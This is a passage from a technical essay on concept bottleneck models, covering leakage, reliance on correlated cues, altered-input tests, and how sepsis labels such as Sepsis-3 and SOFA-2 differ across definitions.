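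If the probes came close to that level with 100 positives, such concepts would no longer need large training sets. If their scores kept rising into the thousands, the 2017 observation about large amounts of data would still hold. If they levelled off far below the specialists, the embedding would probably lack the needed detail, and the labels would be more useful for retraining the network that produces it.

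The study should count positives because expert findings are often rare. Among 340 random images, a finding present in 3% of them would appear about ten times. Testing takes more. To estimate a recall of about 80% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, researchers need roughly

n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246

positive examples. At 3%, that means labelling about 8,200 random images. A better embedding can reduce the number of labels needed for training, but it doesn't change this calculation. Reading only the images that a detector flags would be faster but, as with chart review, would leave its recall unknown.

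## Whether an accurate concept predictor has learned the concept

A concept predictor can match nearly every label without using the feature that the concept names. In the earlier example, a clinic's X-ray machine leaves a mark on its images. One detector responds to bone spurs and another to the mark. If the mark appears on exactly the images that show spurs, both detectors get a perfect score on ordinary test images, and their outputs differ only when someone alters an image.

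| Invented X-ray | Detector that responds to spurs | Detector that responds to the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Spur and mark | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Spur removed, mark kept | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Mark removed, spur kept | 0.9 | 0.1 |

A good score on concept labels can hide three faults:

- *Reliance on a correlated cue.* The predictor responds to something that usually accompanies the concept, such as the mark.
- *Leakage.* The predicted concept carries information beyond the concept's meaning, and the task predictor uses it.
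- *Dependence on the wrong region.* The prediction depends on a part of the input where the concept isn't visible, as when a network computes the colour of a bird's tail from its head.

Using the right part of an image, responding to the concept itself and leaking no extra information often occur together, but they don't have to. A network can compute "striped" from the right part of a zebra photograph and still respond to the colours instead of the stripes. A detector that responds only to bone spurs can still leak information about the severity of arthritis if it gives large spurs higher probabilities than small ones and large spurs tend to go with severe arthritis.

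Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, worked out how accurate a predictor can be if it uses only correlated cues. Suppose there are s cues, each of which appears in at least a share β of the images. When a cue appears, it gives the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. Some predictor that uses only these cues then has an error of at most

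α + (1 − β)ˢ.

The first term covers misleading cues, and the second covers photographs with no cue, assuming the cues occur independently. If ten cues each appear in 40% of photographs and are right 98% of the time, the error rate is at most 0.02 + 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.026. A program could therefore get the colour of a bird's tail right in over 97% of photographs without using any pixels from the tail.

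### How a probability can give away the decision

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, illustrate leakage with a system that tells dogs from cats using concepts such as "tail". Here is a version with invented numbers. Every animal in the photographs has a visible tail, and the concept predictor gives "tail" a probability t of 0.9 for each dog and 0.6 for each cat. Both round to "present", so the concept accuracy is 100%. The true concept is the same for every animal, so it cannot help to tell them apart. But the task predictor could compute

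p(dog) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s = 20(t − 0.75).

This gives 0.95 for the dogs and 0.05 for the cats, so every decision is right. A user who asks for the reason would find "tail: present" in both cases.

Correcting a concept's value can also turn a correct decision into a wrong one. If a user confirms that a cat has a tail by changing 0.6 to 1, s rises to 5 and the probability of "dog" rises to 0.99.

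Joint training can encourage this, as the knee example showed. In 2021, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues reported in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage also occurs without joint training. Their task was to predict whether a handwritten digit was odd or even using only the concepts "is a four" and "is a five". They removed all the fours and fives from the data, so the correct label for both concepts was always "no" and couldn't help predict odd or even. They first trained the concept predictor on these labels, then trained a second network to predict odd or even from the predictor's two probabilities. The second network was right 69% of the time, compared with the 50% they expected.

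This happens because a probability reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not four". Digits that look a little like a four get slightly higher values than digits that look nothing like one. These small differences put the images in an order, which correlated closely (−0.72) with the main direction in which the images varied. That direction alone was enough to predict whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

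Mahinpei and colleagues also used a task with the same structure as the pedestrian example, in which the network had labels for only two of the three relevant facts. A classifier given the true values of those two facts had an AUROC of 0.875, while the jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999. Each of the bottleneck's two outputs also predicted the unlabelled fact with an AUROC of about 0.75, although the facts were unrelated. The researchers then added an unlabelled output, hoping it would represent the third fact. It did not do so consistently, and the labelled outputs still contained information about each other.

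In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn As Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found leakage in the knee X-ray models by grading arthritis from one finding at a time. A model given the predicted value of a finding should do no better than one given the radiologists' record of it. With the radiologists' records, errors ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the finding. With jointly trained predictions, they ranged from 0.44 to 0.50, so the single predicted number must have carried information about the rest of the knee. Independent training gave errors of 0.58 to 0.79, close to those from the radiologists' records, and Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that it might be the only one of the three training schemes that works as intended.

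### Measuring leakage

If a predicted concept contains only what its name says, it should be no more useful for the decision than the true concept. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* turns this into a score. The researchers first rank the k concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the decision, starting with the weakest. They then train two simple classifiers to predict the decision from the first ℓ concepts on the list. One classifier uses the predicted concepts and gets an F1 score of P(ℓ), while the other uses the true concepts and gets T(ℓ). They repeat this for every ℓ from 1 to k and average the gaps, counting negative gaps as zero:

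LEAK = [max(P(1) − T(1), 0) + … + max(P(k) − T(k), 0)] / (kZ).

Here Z is 1 minus the average of the T scores. Dividing by it makes the highest possible value 1.

Suppose there are three concepts. The true concepts give F1 scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the predicted concepts give 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. The gaps are 0.3, 0.2 and 0, which average 0.17. The true scores average 0.5, so Z is 0.5 and the leakage is 0.33. Most of the leakage comes from the first gap, where the least relevant concept should have been almost useless.

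The table gives results for the three image collections on which the same researchers compared machine labels with human labels. Depending on the collection, the decision was whether a computer-generated scene contained a red pill-shaped object, whether a celebrity was male or female, or which species a bird belonged to.

| Bottleneck | Source of concept labels | Scenes | Celebrities | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
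| Ordinary | Reference labels | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary | LLaVA | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| LaBo | CLIP | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Label-free | CLIP | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM | Grounding DINO | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

Reference labels did not prevent leakage, and no source of labels was best on every dataset. VLG-CBM had almost no leakage on the scene dataset but nearly the maximum on the celebrity dataset. In the bottleneck with reference labels, much of the leakage on the celebrity dataset came from a few concepts, especially "big lips" and "bald".

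A low leakage score can also have causes other than well-learned concepts. On the scenes, VLG-CBM's F1 for the decision was 0.52, close to guessing, so its concepts leaked little because they contained little useful information. On the birds, the true attributes already identify the species, so the predicted attributes can add less information.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* uses a different test. It retrains a model after shuffling the concept labels among the images, so that the labels no longer relate to the image or the decision. If the model still makes good decisions, it must be using information that the concept labels don't provide, which is called leakage. A label-free model showed strong leakage on this test because its task predictor used continuous scores that differed between classes.

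Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with mutual information. For concept i, their score is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)),

where H(y) is the uncertainty about the decision before anyone looks at the concept. In the example with tails, if dogs and cats are equally common, H(y) is one bit. The true concept removes none of this uncertainty and the predicted probability removes all of it, so the score is 1, the maximum. A companion score, ICL, applies the same comparison to pairs of concepts, to find out whether "tail" reveals more about "whiskers" than it should.

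In one of their experiments, two models were both 100% accurate on the concepts and on the decision for images of simple 3D shapes. They differed only in the weight λ on concept errors, which was 0.1 for the first model and 0.01 for the second. When the researchers replaced all the predicted concepts with the true ones, the first model did as well as a task predictor trained on the true concepts, while the second was 67 percentage points less accurate. The leakage scores distinguished the two models, but concept accuracy, F1 and AUROC did not. Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

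These scores apply only to information that passes through the concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design had a CTL of 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for an ordinary bottleneck. That design scored low because it predicts the decision from the image rather than from its concepts. A leakage score is therefore meaningful only if the decision depends on the concepts.

### Reducing leakage

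The most direct remedy is to round each probability to 0 or 1 before the task predictor uses it. In the example with tails, every animal then gets a 1, and the task predictor can no longer separate dogs from cats. Parisini and colleagues measured almost no leakage in independently trained models with rounded concepts. But rounding lowers accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete.

Rounding may not be enough if there are many concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues divided a set of digit images along random boundaries and used the side each image fell on as a yes-or-no "concept". These concepts were meaningless, but adding more of them improved predictions of whether the digit was odd or even. Ten yes-or-no answers allow 1,024 combinations, many of which may occur mostly with one class.

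Sun and colleagues replace the learned task predictor with a fixed table of the concepts that belong to each class. The score for a class is the sum of the probabilities of its concepts. "Tail" belongs to both dogs and cats, so it adds the same amount to both scores, whether its probability is 0.6 or 0.9. They report much less leakage than in earlier models. But they also train the concept predictor on the class labels, so it could learn to raise the probability of a concept listed only for cats whenever the animal looks like a cat, even if that concept isn't visible.

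Independent training also limits leakage. Raising λ in joint training does too, but Parisini and colleagues found that leakage levelled off above zero, and that the model often failed to learn the decision when λ was too high.

Training can also penalise the extra information directly. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that ordinary training requires each concept's internal value to reveal the concept but lets it reveal other things too. The paper adds a penalty that pulls the value towards a target set only by the concept label, +3 for "present" and −3 for "absent". Suppose that when a tail is present, the internal value for "tail" is 2.2 for dogs and 0.4 for cats. The squared distances from +3 are 0.64 and 6.76, so training pushes the cats' value up more strongly and the difference between the animals shrinks.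 The paper reports that corrections work better with this method than with existing alternatives.

The penalty can only remove information that goes beyond the labels. If every X-ray with a spur also has the machine's mark, a detector that responds to the mark can match both targets exactly and incur no penalty. Rounding and independent training have the same limitation, since neither changes what the detector responds to.

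### The dispute over harmless leakage

Some researchers think trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage is harmless if the model meets two conditions. First, it must keep all the information in the input that bears on the decision but is missing from the concepts. Second, it must keep what it has learned about each concept in the part that a correction changes, so that a correction doesn't erase the extra information or leave an old copy of the concept elsewhere.

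He concedes that some leaky models almost stop responding to corrections when the list of concepts is incomplete. To fix this, he adds a term to the training loss that measures the error in the decision when every concept is set to its true value. This restored the effect of corrections in several designs, and it also worked on an ordinary network with no concept loss. During training, he overwrote 22 of that network's internal units with true bird attributes. The network learned to respond to corrections, and the units learned to predict their attributes with an average AUROC of 0.81.

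Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) reply in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that people rarely correct every concept. They prove that corrections can do unlimited harm even when one of Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions holds exactly and the other very nearly does. This happens because a task predictor can learn to compensate for the concept predictor's mistakes. Suppose a network tends to miss spurs in knees of a certain shape, and an unnamed value compensates by adding 0.9 to the grade of those knees. If a radiologist enters the missing spur, the system adds another 0.9 and the grade is too high.

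They tested this on 80 sets of 50 bird attributes, correcting the attributes in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's extra term, correcting all 50 slightly improved the decisions on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the model at some point did worse than with no corrections. Adding a penalty for any single correction that makes the decision worse reduced this to 51.4%, with almost no change in accuracy. The harm was small in both cases. At the worst point, the average loss was 0.0054 higher than with no corrections, or 0.0004 higher with the penalty. The proof doesn't guarantee that the harm would also be small on data other than birds.

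Parisini and colleagues give a medical example in which this problem might be serious. A system recommends cancer treatment from concepts that describe a local tissue sample, such as how aggressive the tumour looks. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts, so the network may encode signs of spread in the aggressiveness score. If a doctor then corrects that score, the recommendation could change as if the correction were also evidence about whether the cancer had spread.

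*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) takes a middle position, accepting leakage about the decision if engineers control it and the concepts are incomplete, but treating leakage between concepts as always undesirable. This seems reasonable for a system whose users mainly want accurate decisions. However, the dispute is about what happens after the model has computed its concepts. A model could satisfy Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions and respond well to every correction, yet still detect bone spurs from the mark left by the machine.

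### Where in the image a prediction comes from

Margeloiu and colleagues used *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect an output, to find out which pixels a concept depends on. For "wing pattern", the maps highlighted the whole bird, not just the wing. For "leg colour", none of the three saliency methods they tried highlighted the leg. The results were similar for joint and independent training, so independent training, which had prevented leakage, did not fix this problem. But the researchers suspected that existing saliency methods might not suit concept bottleneck models, so the maps are only suggestive.

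Raman and colleagues tested this more directly by covering parts of the image. If a network predicts a tail's colour from the tail itself, covering the tail should change the prediction, and covering another part should not. The table shows the average change in a concept's probability, where the largest possible change is 1.

| Model and images | Concept's own region covered | Unrelated region covered |
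|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck, birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Label-free, birds | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Concept embedding model, birds | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Ordinary bottleneck, everyday scenes | 0.144 | 0.095 |

For birds, which part the researchers covered made almost no difference to the network's predictions. In one example, the network still predicted the tail colour correctly with the tail blacked out, presumably from the head and body. The predictions of concept embedding models changed less when an unrelated part was covered, but they changed just as little when the relevant part was covered. The results were somewhat better for everyday scenes, where the concepts were objects such as bowls and spoons, which can appear in many combinations.

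The problem can arise even without a correlated cue. Raman and colleagues generated images with a square or a triangle in each of several positions. They chose each shape independently, so the shape in one position gave no information about the shape in another. The networks learned to identify every shape perfectly. The researchers then searched for the most disruptive change to the pixels outside a shape's position. These changes shifted the shape's predicted probability by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in the deepest networks. Such changes are unlikely to occur in ordinary images, so the result matters more for deliberate attacks than for daily use.

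Stopping training early, penalizing large weights and training on disruptive images did not solve the problem without reducing accuracy. Varied training data helped more with ordinary images. Raman and colleagues looked for pairs of images in which a concept had the same true value but the network gave it very different probabilities. These differences shrank as they trained the network on more combinations of concepts.

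VLG-CBM ties each concept to a region using its detector's boxes. Training on the cropped boxes discourages reliance on the background, but the finished concept predictor still receives the whole image. VLG-CBM's leakage score of 0.92 on celebrities shows that boxes do not guarantee clean concepts.

### Testing with altered inputs

The best evidence that a predictor follows a concept comes from tests that change only that concept in the input. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) does this with 38,400 generated images of 33 bird species, each showing a bird with one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown instead of a blue one. Given that image, a concept bottleneck model predicted exactly the attributes of a normal blue jay, including the blue crown.

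| | Correct on ordinary photographs | New attribute detected | Old attribute correctly absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 95.9% | 40.8% | 51.6% |
| Joint bottleneck | 96.1% | 34.3% | 54.0% |
| Concept embedding model | 77.9% | 45.7% | 87.2% |
| People | 79.4% | 94.0% | 96.8% |

The first two columns are not directly comparable. Most attributes are absent from any ordinary photograph, so a model that often predicts "absent" can score well there, while the new attribute is always present in the altered pictures. A tendency to predict "absent" could therefore explain some of the drop, but not why the independent bottleneck still predicted the old attribute in 48.4% of the pictures. The simplest explanation is that the model recognized the species and predicted its usual attributes. Training on labels for individual photographs, instead of one set for each species, did not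 help, and independent bottlenecks trained this way detected only 32.8% of the new attributes.

Vision-language models had the same problem to a lesser extent. When they had to choose among the possible values of an attribute, the best of six models picked the new value 46.8% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people and 9.3% for guessing. The models picked the old value 18% to 27% of the time. These results suggest that pretraining on captions doesn't by itself prevent reliance on correlated cues, though all six models date from 2025 or earlier and newer ones may do better.

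A complete test would need two kinds of altered input. In the first, researchers change only the concept, and the prediction should change. In the second, they keep the concept and change something else, such as the machine's mark, the background or another concept, and the prediction should stay the same. A detector that changes its answer after any edit would pass the first half and fail the second. To detect leakage as well, researchers should compare the probabilities, not just the rounded answers. If editing a cat's face to look like a dog's raises the probability of "tail" from 0.6 to 0.9, the rounded answer is still "present", but the probability carries information about the species.

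The altered inputs are hard to produce because generators often change the wrong thing or nothing at all. For each combination of species and attribute, Bader and colleagues generated 500 pictures, used a vision-language model to select the best 50, and had people check samples. For X-rays, radiologists would have to confirm that the spur was gone and the rest of the knee was unchanged. Editing software can also leave traces that a detector responds to, so some images should go through the same software without changing the concept.

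## Whether the labels capture the concept they name

A detector can pass every test with altered inputs and still be wrong about patients if its training labels record something other than the concept. Sepsis is a hard case because, as *Assessment of Clinical Criteria for Sepsis* (Seymour, Liu and colleagues, 2016) points out, doctors have no definitive test for it. A researcher who doubts a sepsis label therefore can't check it against a known correct answer.

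### Turning a definition into a label

In 2016, an international task force defined sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction due to a dysregulated response to infection. This was the third such definition and is called Sepsis-3. Hospital databases do not record a dysregulated response, so the task force also chose criteria that software could compute: a suspected infection together with a rise of at least two points in the *SOFA score* (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment). SOFA gives 0 to 4 points for each of six systems (brain, lungs, circulation, liver, kidneys and blood clotting), for a total of 0 to 24.

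A program that follows the rules of Seymour and colleagues works in three steps:

1. It looks for a patient who had both antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test of blood or another fluid for microbes. If the antibiotics came first, the culture must follow within 24 hours. If the culture came first, the antibiotics must follow within 72 hours.
2. It takes the earlier of the two as the time of suspected infection, t₀.
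3. It looks for the rise in SOFA between 48 hours before t₀ and 24 hours after it.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis*, measure the rise from the lowest score so far in that window. The label is 1 if, at any hour t in the window,

SOFA(t) − min SOFA(s) ≥ 2, where s runs from the start of the window to t.

The first step records what doctors did, so the label misses patients whose infections nobody suspected and can include patients who received antibiotics as a precaution. In *Robustness of sepsis-3 criteria in critically ill patients*, Verboom, Frencken and colleagues (2019) checked this in two Dutch intensive care units, where researchers had later judged how likely each infection was. Among 260 patients who met the Sepsis-3 criteria after a suspected infection that began in intensive care, they concluded that 82 (32%)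 had no infection. For infections suspected at admission, the figure was 10%.

The criteria also don't require the infection to have caused the organ failure. Of 11,791 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital, 59.9% involved a suspected infection, 75.2% had a SOFA score of at least 2, and 49.1% had both. If the two were unrelated, about 45% would have had both. Some patients with both were probably in intensive care for another reason and happened to have a suspected infection.

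Sepsis has no definitive test, so Seymour and colleagues judged the criteria partly by how well they predicted death, which should be more common in sepsis than in a mild infection. Among intensive care patients with suspected infection, SOFA predicted death with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.64 for SIRS, an older set of signs of inflammation such as fever and a fast heart rate. This is a reason to prefer SOFA, but intensive care patients die of many things besides sepsis.

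### Three onset times for one patient

A system that warns of sepsis needs labels with a time attached, but Sepsis-3 does not specify when sepsis begins. Researchers have used the time of the organ failure, the time of the suspected infection, or whichever came first.

Three hours after an invented patient arrives in intensive care, their SOFA score rises from 1 to 3. A doctor takes a blood culture at hour 9 and starts antibiotics at hour 11. Sepsis began at hour 9 if onset means suspected infection, but at hour 3 under the other two definitions. A study that excludes patients who developed sepsis within four hours of arrival, because there was little time to predict it, would keep this patient only if it used suspected infection as the onset.

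One research group applied all three readings to the same Boston database, with a four-hour exclusion like this one, and got between 867 and 2,178 sepsis cases. They then trained decision trees, a neural network and a survival model on each version. For a fixed reading, the choice of model changed the AUROC by 1% to 5%, while the choice of reading changed it by up to 6%. The best model on the hardest version scored lower than the worst model on the easiest, so anyone comparing those two results from separate papers would have picked the wrong model.

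This gap came largely from differences in which patients each reading excluded. When the researchers removed the same early cases under every reading, the differences in scores shrank. A high score under one reading is also not evidence that the reading is medically right.

### Small changes to the criteria

Seymour and colleagues mainly tested whether a patient's SOFA score was at least 2, and added a test for a rise in the score at the task force's request. Later researchers have used both tests, with time windows of different lengths. Verboom and colleagues tried four combinations of test and window on 1,081 patients with a suspected infection at admission and 501 who developed one in intensive care. The table shows the share who counted as having sepsis under each combination.

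| Criterion for organ failure | Infection at admission | Infection in intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Rise of 2 within four days | 90% | 52% |
| Rise of 2 within two days | 68% | 22% |
| Score of 2 or more within four days | 96% | 99% |
| Score of 2 or more on the first day of infection | 89% | 96% |

People already in intensive care usually have some organ failure, so nearly all of them reach a score of 2 whether or not an infection made them worse. Death rates don't show which of the four versions is right, because the rate among patients infected at admission was 27% to 28% under all of them.

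Papers that use the name Sepsis-3 can therefore be about quite different patients, as two that used the Boston database show. *Using machine learning methods to predict in-hospital mortality of sepsis patients* identifies infections from diagnosis codes and requires a SOFA score above 2. *A Machine Learning Sepsis Prediction Algorithm for Intended Intensive Care Unit Use* describes a system whose developers required cultures, antibiotics and a rise in the score of at least 2.

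### Five definitions in one hospital

Sepsis-3 is also one of several competing definitions of sepsis. *Comparison of Sepsis Definitions as Automated Criteria* (2021) compares five sets of criteria on 286,759 stays by non-surgical adult patients at a hospital in St. Louis.

| Criteria | Share of stays with sepsis | Hours from admission to onset | Died in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-1, the first international definition | 11.3% | 2.9 | 13.6% |
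| Sepsis-3 | 7.5% | 4.1 | 18.8% |
| Diagnosis codes | 7.2% | Not given | 20.4% |
| US Medicare and Medicaid measure of severe sepsis | 4.8% | 7.6 | 22.5% |
| US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | 4.4% | 4.6 | 24.1% |

The totals understate the disagreement, because similar numbers of patients can meet two criteria without being the same patients. Sepsis-3 was met in 21,550 stays and the CDC's criteria in 12,494, but only 7,763 stays met both. That is 36% of the Sepsis-3 cases, 62% of the CDC cases, and 30% of the 26,281 stays that met at least one. A program that reproduced the CDC's labels perfectly would have an F1 of only 0.46 against the Sepsis-3 labels.

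The same two criteria agree on 93.5% of all stays, mostly because both find no sepsis in the great majority. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the two labellers assigned their labels independently, at the same rates, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_e is 88.8%, so κ = (0.935 − 0.888)/(1 − 0.888), or about 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

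Kappa was lower still in the Dutch units. Trained researchers there attended the daily rounds and recorded sepsis by an older definition based on inflammation and organ failure. For infections at admission, their judgement matched Sepsis-3 in 64% of patients, a kappa of about 0.14. Verboom and colleagues did not intend to judge which was better, and the definitions differed as well as the labellers. But a hospital that replaced one set of labels with the other would train its system to find largely different patients.

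In the Boston hospital, Sepsis-3 and five other methods identified sepsis in between 9.0% and 49.1% of admissions. The lowest figure came from codes that name sepsis explicitly. Of the patients with those codes, 30.1% died, compared with 14.5% of those who met Sepsis-3. A system trained on the codes would learn to recognize the sickest patients. Milder cases, where a warning might help more, would count as negatives in its training data.

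### The 2025 revision of the score

*Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, October 2025) presents the first update to SOFA since 1996. It draws on a panel of 60 specialists and data from 3.34 million patients in nine countries. SOFA-2 keeps the six organ systems but changes many thresholds and accounts for newer treatments. *SOFA-2 represents meaningful progress* adds that the new score has explicit rules for patients on long-term dialysis and for missing measurements, which hospitals used to handle differently.

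The definition of sepsis has not changed with it. In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues advised using both scores until experts agree on updated sepsis criteria.

A small change in how a score assigns points can reverse the label for a patient in the same condition. Suppose a patient has low blood pressure, which scores 1, and a doctor starts a low dose of norepinephrine, a drug that raises it. The old score rises by two points to 3, so the patient is labelled as having sepsis if an infection is also suspected. SOFA-2 gives the same dose only 2 points, so the score rises by one and the label is 0.

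In a large US database, Ranzani and colleagues found that 49% of patients had the same total score under SOFA-2 as under the original SOFA, 40% had a lower one and 11% a higher one. *Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score* reports that only 24.5% of first-day scores were unchanged. The sepsis label is more stable than the score because it depends on a rise of at least two points, and a patient whose total is 9 under SOFA and 7 under SOFA-2 may still have had that rise. Among 74,615 patients with suspected infection in the United States and the Netherlands, Zhu and colleagues found that the two scores gave the same sepsis label for 89.6%, a kappa of about 0.79. SOFA-2 added the label for 6.8% of patients and removed it for 3.5%. *A Comparative Evaluation of SIRS, NEWS2, SOFA, and the Novel SOFA-2 Score* reports that SOFA-2 kept 249 of 269 sepsis cases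 and added none.

The time of onset also matters for warning systems. In the larger study, both scores labelled 33,701 patients as having sepsis, but they gave different onset hours for 39% of them.

An existing system might therefore appear to get worse even though it hasn't changed. A system that reproduced the old labels perfectly on those 74,615 patients would have 87% recall and 93% precision against the new ones. Hospitals can recompute their labels only if they kept the underlying measurements, not just a yes or no for each patient, and even then old records may lack some of what SOFA-2 needs, such as the type of breathing support.

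### Signs, birds and chest X-rays

Road signs are much easier to label than sepsis because the law defines each sign. Many of the signs that Mapillary's annotators left unclassified were too small, blurred or hidden to identify. A sharper photograph would resolve most of these cases, but more data about a patient would not show which definition of sepsis to use.

The bird photographs fall in between. A black belly is easy to recognise when it is visible, but the labels are set by majority vote within each species, so a crow photographed from behind is still labelled as having one. To match that label, a network has to infer the belly's colour from the rest of the bird. Training on these labels is therefore partly responsible for the reliance on the wrong region that Raman and colleagues found.

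An independently trained bottleneck model matched the recorded attributes of ordinary bird photographs more often than people did, but people did far better on the altered pictures. The species-level labels may also explain why the model did better on the ordinary photographs.

The main problem with chest X-ray labels is that radiologists' reports leave out some findings. CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 images, has labels for 14 findings that a program extracted from these reports. If a report doesn't mention a finding, the label is blank, and engineers have to decide what a blank means. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 X-rays show an enlarged heart, but the reports mention it for only 80 of them. If the engineers treat every blank as "absent", a detector that correctly finds all 100 will appear to raise 20 false alarms, so its measured precision will be 80%. A detector that learned to predict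 when radiologists mention an enlarged heart would score higher.

These collections are typical of the field. *Measuring What Matters* reviews the ten datasets that appear most often in 123 papers on concept bottleneck models. Six have annotations with known errors or uncertainty, five have missing annotations, and eight include concepts that are partly a matter of opinion. The bird collection, which has all three problems, appears in 72 of the papers.

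### How poor labels affect a concept model

With real data, it is hard to tell whether a bad result comes from the model or the labels. *Measuring What Matters* avoids this problem by using computer-generated pictures of robots, where each robot belongs to one of two fictional types depending on its body parts. Because a program draws each robot, every concept label can be exactly right, and the researchers can then make the labels worse on purpose.

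The experiment compared concepts from the true rule with concepts that annotators might list after seeing only some of the robots. The robots' feet come in ten shapes, five pointed and five flat, and the rule depends on whether they are pointed. The imagined annotators saw only six shapes and listed each as a separate concept. In other versions, CLIP supplied the labels for the same list, a language model wrote the list, or CLIP chose it. The table shows the accuracy of the basic bottleneck before and after every predicted concept was replaced with its true value. An ordinary network reached 88% accuracy.

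| Concepts and labels | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| True rule, correct labels | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Annotators' list, correct labels | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| Annotators' list, CLIP's labels | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| Language model's list | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Words chosen by CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% |

The second row shows that correct labels are not enough if the concepts draw the wrong distinctions. Robots with one of the four unseen foot shapes made up 40% of the test. For these robots, all six foot concepts were correctly "absent", so the bottleneck did not indicate whether the feet were pointed. Even after correction, the model classified only 77% of them correctly, compared with 92% of the other robots.

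In the last three rows, giving the model the correct concept labels lowered its accuracy. To find out why, the researchers rounded each predicted probability to 0 or 1. Accuracy fell by a similar amount even though rounding changed none of the predicted labels, so the models had been relying on leakage. The researchers found the same drop on two real datasets.

The third row also uses a different training method, the label-free one, so its gap from the second row is not due to label quality alone. A probabilistic version of the bottleneck allows a cleaner comparison because its design stayed the same. When CLIP's labels replaced correct ones, its accuracy fell from 86.1% to 82.1% before correction and from 86.1% to 73.8% after, so measuring accuracy only before correction would miss most of the loss.

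The effect of errors depends on which concepts they affect as well as how many there are. The researchers compared a simulated expert, who corrected concepts with 80% accuracy, with a language model of about the same accuracy. The expert's corrections achieved 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections did, and the language model's achieved 11%. The expert's mistakes were spread evenly, while the language model was guessing about whether robots had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. This fits the earlier finding by Park, Mun and colleagues that a few vulnerable concepts account for most of the harm from wrong labels. An average error rate for a set of labels could therefore hide errors concentrated in the concepts where they do the most harm.

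Small error rates also add up when a decision needs many concepts to be right. In a second benchmark, a model checks Sudoku grids using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. If each concept is wrong 1% of the time, independently, then 1 − 0.99²⁷, or 24%, of grids have at least one mistake. At a 3% error rate, 56% do. When the researchers made the images blurrier, each concept detector became a few percentage points less accurate, but the share of grids with a mistake rose from a quarter to more than half.

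The robots are much simpler than patients, and these experiments compare sources of labels instead of adding errors in controlled amounts. The experiments give a good idea of how poor labels do harm, but not of how many wrong labels a hospital could tolerate.

### Recording disagreement in the label

One reply is that it is a mistake to look for a single correct label. If specialists disagree about whether a patient has sepsis, their disagreement is information about the patient or about the concept of sepsis, and that information is lost when the label can only be 0 or 1.

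The training method described earlier can handle such labels without changes. Suppose two of three radiologists see a bone spur, so c = 0.67. The slope of the cross-entropy loss is still (p − c)z, so training pushes the predicted probability towards 0.67 instead of 1. A radiologist who sees that number knows that colleagues might disagree about this X-ray.

Evidence from sepsis gives this reply some support. Zhu and colleagues found that 15.6% of intensive care patients died when both SOFA scores labelled them as having sepsis, 8% to 9% when only one did, and 6.7% when neither did. The disputed patients were, on average, less ill than the clear cases and more ill than the rest, a difference that would have been lost if a label had forced them into either group.

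However, people also disagree because of mistakes. A value of 0.67 might mean that the spur is tiny, that the image is blurred, or that the third radiologist was in a hurry. Disagreement over a tiny spur is worth teaching to a network, but a blurred image needs replacing and a hasty label needs correcting. Averaging also can't correct an error that all the labellers share. Sepsis-3 requires a doctor to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, so every version of it misses patients whose infection nobody suspected, and perfect agreement between versions would not reveal this.

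Recording the reasons for a disagreement therefore seems better than recording just its size. For sepsis, a database could store a separate label and onset time for each definition, which takes little extra work because software computes them all. For images, it could distinguish "absent" from "not visible" and "not mentioned". The annotators of the bird photographs did record when a part was not visible and how certain they were, but the majority vote discarded both. A nurse still needs a single alarm, so someone has to choose which definition triggers it. With separate labels, the hospital can change that choice later without going back to the charts.

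## Whether the mapping holds in a new hospital or on a new road

Engineers train a concept predictor on patients from a few hospitals, or on streets in a few cities, and customers then use it somewhere else, often for years. Its original test scores may not apply there, even if the labels were good and the predictor learned the right concept.

### What can change between hospitals

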